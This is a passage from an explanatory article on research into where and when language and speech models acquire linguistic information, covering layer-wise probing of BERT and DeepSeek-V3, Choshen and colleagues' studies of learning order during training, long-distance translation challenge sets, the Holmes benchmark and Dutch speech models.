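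For English, probes identified inflection with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy for the dictionary word started at 80 to 100% and declined with depth. Li and Subramani also trained control probes on labels assigned at random to each word form, to see how much a probe could achieve by memorising. The dictionary-word probes were barely more accurate than these controls, so their high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects recognising familiar word forms. The inflection probes were much more accurate than the controls.

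Expected layer measures where information is added, and a model can add information early and then keep it. A grammatical property that remains readable at every layer is therefore consistent with the pipeline. These results also do not test the correction for length, because every example is a single word and so has the same context length, 0 under the 2021 definition.

Acevedo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, without training probes. For syntax, they collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They then measured whether two sentences whose vectors are close together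 in the model have partners whose vectors are also close together. The similarity is 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

When they represented each sentence by its last six tokens in order, the similarity for matching syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity for matching meaning was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower only at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same general pattern.

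Acevedo and colleagues describe this as partial confirmation of the pipeline. Meaning emerges later than syntax, but syntax persists, so the two overlap through much of the network. They also found that removing the shared semantic component from the vectors had little effect on syntactic similarity, while removing the syntactic component did affect semantic similarity. One would expect this asymmetry if the model builds meaning partly out of syntax, but the asymmetry does not establish an order of processing.

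The experiment does not control for context length, which would be hard because it compares whole sentences rather than marked spans. Sentence pairs with matching syntax have the same parts of speech in the same positions, and a model can often recognise a part of speech from the word alone. Paraphrases may use different words in a different order, so a model has to combine several words before it can represent them as similar. The late rise for meaning may therefore partly reflect how much context the comparison requires, which is close to the explanation that Slobodkin and colleagues proposed for BERT.

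Models of the same size can also differ in which layers hold linguistic information. Fayyaz and colleagues compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five edge-probing tasks. Compared with BERT, the information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They suspect the training objective is responsible, because BERT and XLNet must recover the original words at the top layer, while ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text are replacements.

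### From probes to behaviour

If the layer at which a probe succeeds reflects how a model processes a sentence, it should be related to the model's behavior. *Derivational Probing* offers a little evidence that it is. It tested whether BERT scores sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" above the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base was correct in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. BERT-base tended to form the main verb's links earlier when it failed than when it succeeded, while BERT-large tended to form them later. The paper infers that this step has a best range of layers, but the inference rests on only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, with opposite patterns.

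In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models and found that a probe's accuracy in recovering syntax from a model does not predict the model's performance on tests of grammatical behaviour.

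## Order across layers and order during training: Choshen's related research

In the title of the 2021 paper, "first" means in lower layers. Leshem Choshen, a co-author, has also studied the order in which networks learn things during training. Neither order implies the other, because training adjusts all the layers together, and a skill learned early can end up in any of them.

In some speech models, the order across layers differs from the order during training. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, studied both orders in models that learn from recordings of spoken Dutch. In one of these models, HuBERT-I2, information about individual speech sounds peaked earlier in training than information about syntax, but syntax peaked in lower layers of the trained model than speech sounds did.

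### Long-distance phenomena in translation

Slobodkin and colleagues cite an earlier machine translation result as a reason for studying context length. In *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen and Abend (2019) asked whether Transformers still have trouble with words that belong together but stand far apart. For example, the German verb "trat" means "stepped", but "trat … entgegen" can mean "received", and several words may separate the two parts.

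Ordinary test sets contain few such cases. In the English Web Treebank, which also supplied the dependency examples for the 2021 paper, 62% of grammatical links join words at most one word apart. A system can therefore score well overall and still fail on long links.

Choshen and Abend automatically extracted harder test sets from about 51,000 German–English sentence pairs from books and 3,000 from news. To find differences in word order, they matched each word with its translation and kept sentences in which some pair was at least five positions apart. To find split expressions, they used a parser to search the source sentences for verbs with separate particles, reflexive verbs and, in English only, prepositions separated from their objects, as in "the car we looked for". In a manual check, about 85% of the extracted sentences contained the intended phenomenon.

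The Transformer scored lower on each of these sets than on the full collections. The scores are in BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation. From German to English, the Transformer scored 9.0 on the full books collection and 7.2 on the sentences with large differences in word order.

Annotators also checked the English translations of split German expressions. They judged 60% correct when one word stood between the parts, 54% with two words and 38% with five. The BLEU score for German particle verbs fell only from 7.56 to 7.49 as the minimum distance rose, presumably because BLEU measures the whole sentence.

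Since long links tend to occur in long sentences, Choshen and Abend also drew random samples with matching sentence lengths. In German-to-English translation, scores on the test sets were lower than on any of these samples, so sentence length alone does not explain the difficulty. A similar control would be useful for BERT.

The number of intervening words does not seem to be the whole problem either. In another experiment, Choshen and Abend reordered the tokens in 18-token German sentences before training, using the same new order for every sentence. A Transformer that learned its own representation of word positions did about equally well with and without the shuffling (BLEU of 24.9 and 24.8). An older kind of network, which reads a sentence word by word, fell from 22.3 to 19.7. The Transformer can evidently connect distant positions if the arrangement never changes. Choshen and Abend attribute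 its difficulty with real text to the unusual structure of the expressions and to the varying distances.

These experiments measure whether a translation is right, not which layer does the work.

### Do networks learn the same examples first?

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2020, turned to order during training. They trained many copies of the same network with different random starting points, and recorded which examples each copy classified correctly after each pass through the data. For every example they then calculated

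TP-agreement = networks that classify the example correctly / all networks

TP stands for "true positive". Suppose ten networks each have 60% accuracy. If they learned independently, a typical example would have an agreement of about 0.6. If they all learned the same examples first, 60% of the examples would have an agreement of 1 and the rest would have an agreement of 0.

The results were close to the second pattern. With 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, most pictures in the ImageNet collection soon had an agreement near 0 or near 1. As training continued, pictures moved from near 0 to near 1. Most of the experiments used images, but 100 networks that sorted programming questions by topic behaved the same way.

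To compare different kinds of network, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each example's agreement over the whole of training. A high average means that the networks learned the example early. They then correlated these averages:

| Comparison | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ResNet-50 networks | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
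| Small VGG networks and AdaBoost, using pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Small VGG networks and AdaBoost, using features from a trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 learn in a similar order, although AlexNet is much weaker, with an error rate of 45% against 24%. The stronger network first learns what the weaker one can learn and then goes further. Correlations are low for AdaBoost, a non-neural method that adds simple classifiers one at a time, which suggests that the shared order is not just a matter of some pictures being easy for any method. The correlations for neural networks are somewhat higher than they would be between two individual networks, because each score averages over a group.

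When Hacohen and colleagues assigned labels at random, the networks still memorised the training pictures, but each in its own order. The shared order also disappeared on artificial images of striped patches. It therefore seems to depend on both the networks and the structure of natural data. Hacohen and colleagues leave open what makes a particular example easy.

### The order in which language models learn grammar

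The image results partly motivated a 2021 paper by Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. The researchers trained five small versions of GPT-2, mostly on Wikipedia and books. Four had 4 layers and different random starting points, and one had 12 layers. They also trained two versions of another model, Transformer-XL.

They tested the models at intervals during training on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammatical tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, for example "Galileo had talked to Bell" over "This car had talked to Bell". This tests the model's behaviour without a probe.

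Each model has a list of 67 accuracies at each point in training, and the researchers correlated these lists between models. The correlation among the four small copies was already very high after 10,000 steps, when the models were still poor at predicting text. The correlation between the 4-layer and 12-layer models was above 0.9 when the two predicted text equally well. Training on different text made more difference than a new random start, but its effect shrank as training went on.

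A high correlation at one point in training means that two models do well on the same tests, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they learned them in the same order. Some tests are easy or hard from the outset. A model that uses only word frequency gets seven of the 67 tests entirely right and eight entirely wrong, so any two models that favor common words will correlate to some extent.

Comparing models at different stages of training gives better evidence. Choshen and colleagues compared the 4-layer model throughout its training with fixed snapshots of the 12-layer one. The correlation peaked when their average scores were about equal, and declined once the smaller model scored higher than the snapshot, as expected if both models learn in the same order at different speeds.

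They also compared the 4-layer model with simpler ones to see what it relied on at each stage:

- At the very start it resembled a model that knows only word frequencies, but this similarity soon faded.
- Early in training it was most like a "bag of words" model, which takes account of which words came before but not of their order.
- Later it was more like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words just before it, in order. The similarity to these models also declined with further training, as the network came to use more context.

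Some scores fell during training, which fits this account. In one test, a model can get every item right by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself". The network did well on this test at first and then got worse, as if it had stopped using that simple rule. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists these experiments among eleven studies that found n-gram-like predictions, especially early in training.

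Linguistic categories only partly predicted the course of learning. Scores on the morphology tests, which concern the forms of words, rose together to a median accuracy of 85%, but the tests labelled "syntax" and "semantics" had no typical learning curve. This resembles the 2021 findings on BERT's layers, where the kind of task also only partly predicts order, though neither paper draws this parallel.

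More recent studies also find that models learn in a stable order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, report that models learn simple skills before the skills that combine them, in a consistent order across models. They predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks with an R² of 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, reordered the training text, for instance by the age at which children learn the words, and the models still went through a shared sequence of phases.

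Choshen has also co-written papers for the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Other researchers can use snapshots saved during the training of such models to study the order in which they learn. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), for example, uses 19 snapshots of one model to follow how the model learns to connect a question word with the later place in the sentence where the word belongs.

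### Holmes and the last layer

Choshen returned to probing in *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 208 English datasets, which the team used to probe 59 models. The models did better on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the first two often depend on neighbouring words, while the others require broader context.

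This is close to the context-length explanation for BERT, but Waldis and colleagues did not test it by sorting examples by length. The task format may also contribute, because all 19 morphology datasets have yes-or-no labels, and probes tend to score higher on such tasks than on those with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging.

Holmes also cannot be used to find the order of tasks across layers, because it probes only the last layer, a limitation that Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. Probing only that layer could even put semantics at a disadvantage, since the similarity between paraphrases dropped at the last layer in DeepSeek-V3.

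### Both orders in the same speech models

De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models, two each of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT-I1 and HuBERT-I2, on 831 hours of Dutch speech. Each model has 12 Transformer layers. They measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, at every layer and every 1,000 training steps up to step 100,000.

In Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT-I1, the order across layers is broadly similar to the order during training. Information about acoustics, speech sounds and syllables peaks in successively higher layers, and most information about words and syntax peaks together in layer 7. During training, the models learn acoustics first, then sounds, syllables and words, and finally parts of speech and syntax.

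HuBERT-I2 differs because it learns to predict categories derived from the sixth layer of a trained HuBERT-I1, whereas HuBERT-I1 predicts categories derived from the raw acoustics. That sixth layer represents speech sounds and syllables particularly well, so HuBERT-I2 needs information about them in its final layers to predict the categories. It also learns these structures fastest. The layer order thus depends partly on the training objective, as Fayyaz and colleagues also suspected when they compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA.

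De Heer Kloots and colleagues argue that the patterns may depend more on timescale, the length of signal a model has to combine, than on how abstract a structure is. A word's form, meaning and grammatical properties differ in abstraction but cover the same stretch of sound, and in Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT-I1 they peak in the same layer. Some models learned aspects of word meaning before word form. Syntax may come last in training because it requires combining information from more than one word, which the models only start to do later.

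Slobodkin and colleagues made a similar argument about BERT's layers, though the speech researchers do not draw the comparison. The speech study's evidence for timescale is less direct. The 2021 paper compared short and long examples of the same task, whereas the speech study compares different kinds of structure, and the more abstract kinds usually also cover longer stretches. Syntax could also come late because a model has to recognise words before it can relate them. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose testing this by suppressing information about word forms during training and seeing whether syntax still emerges.
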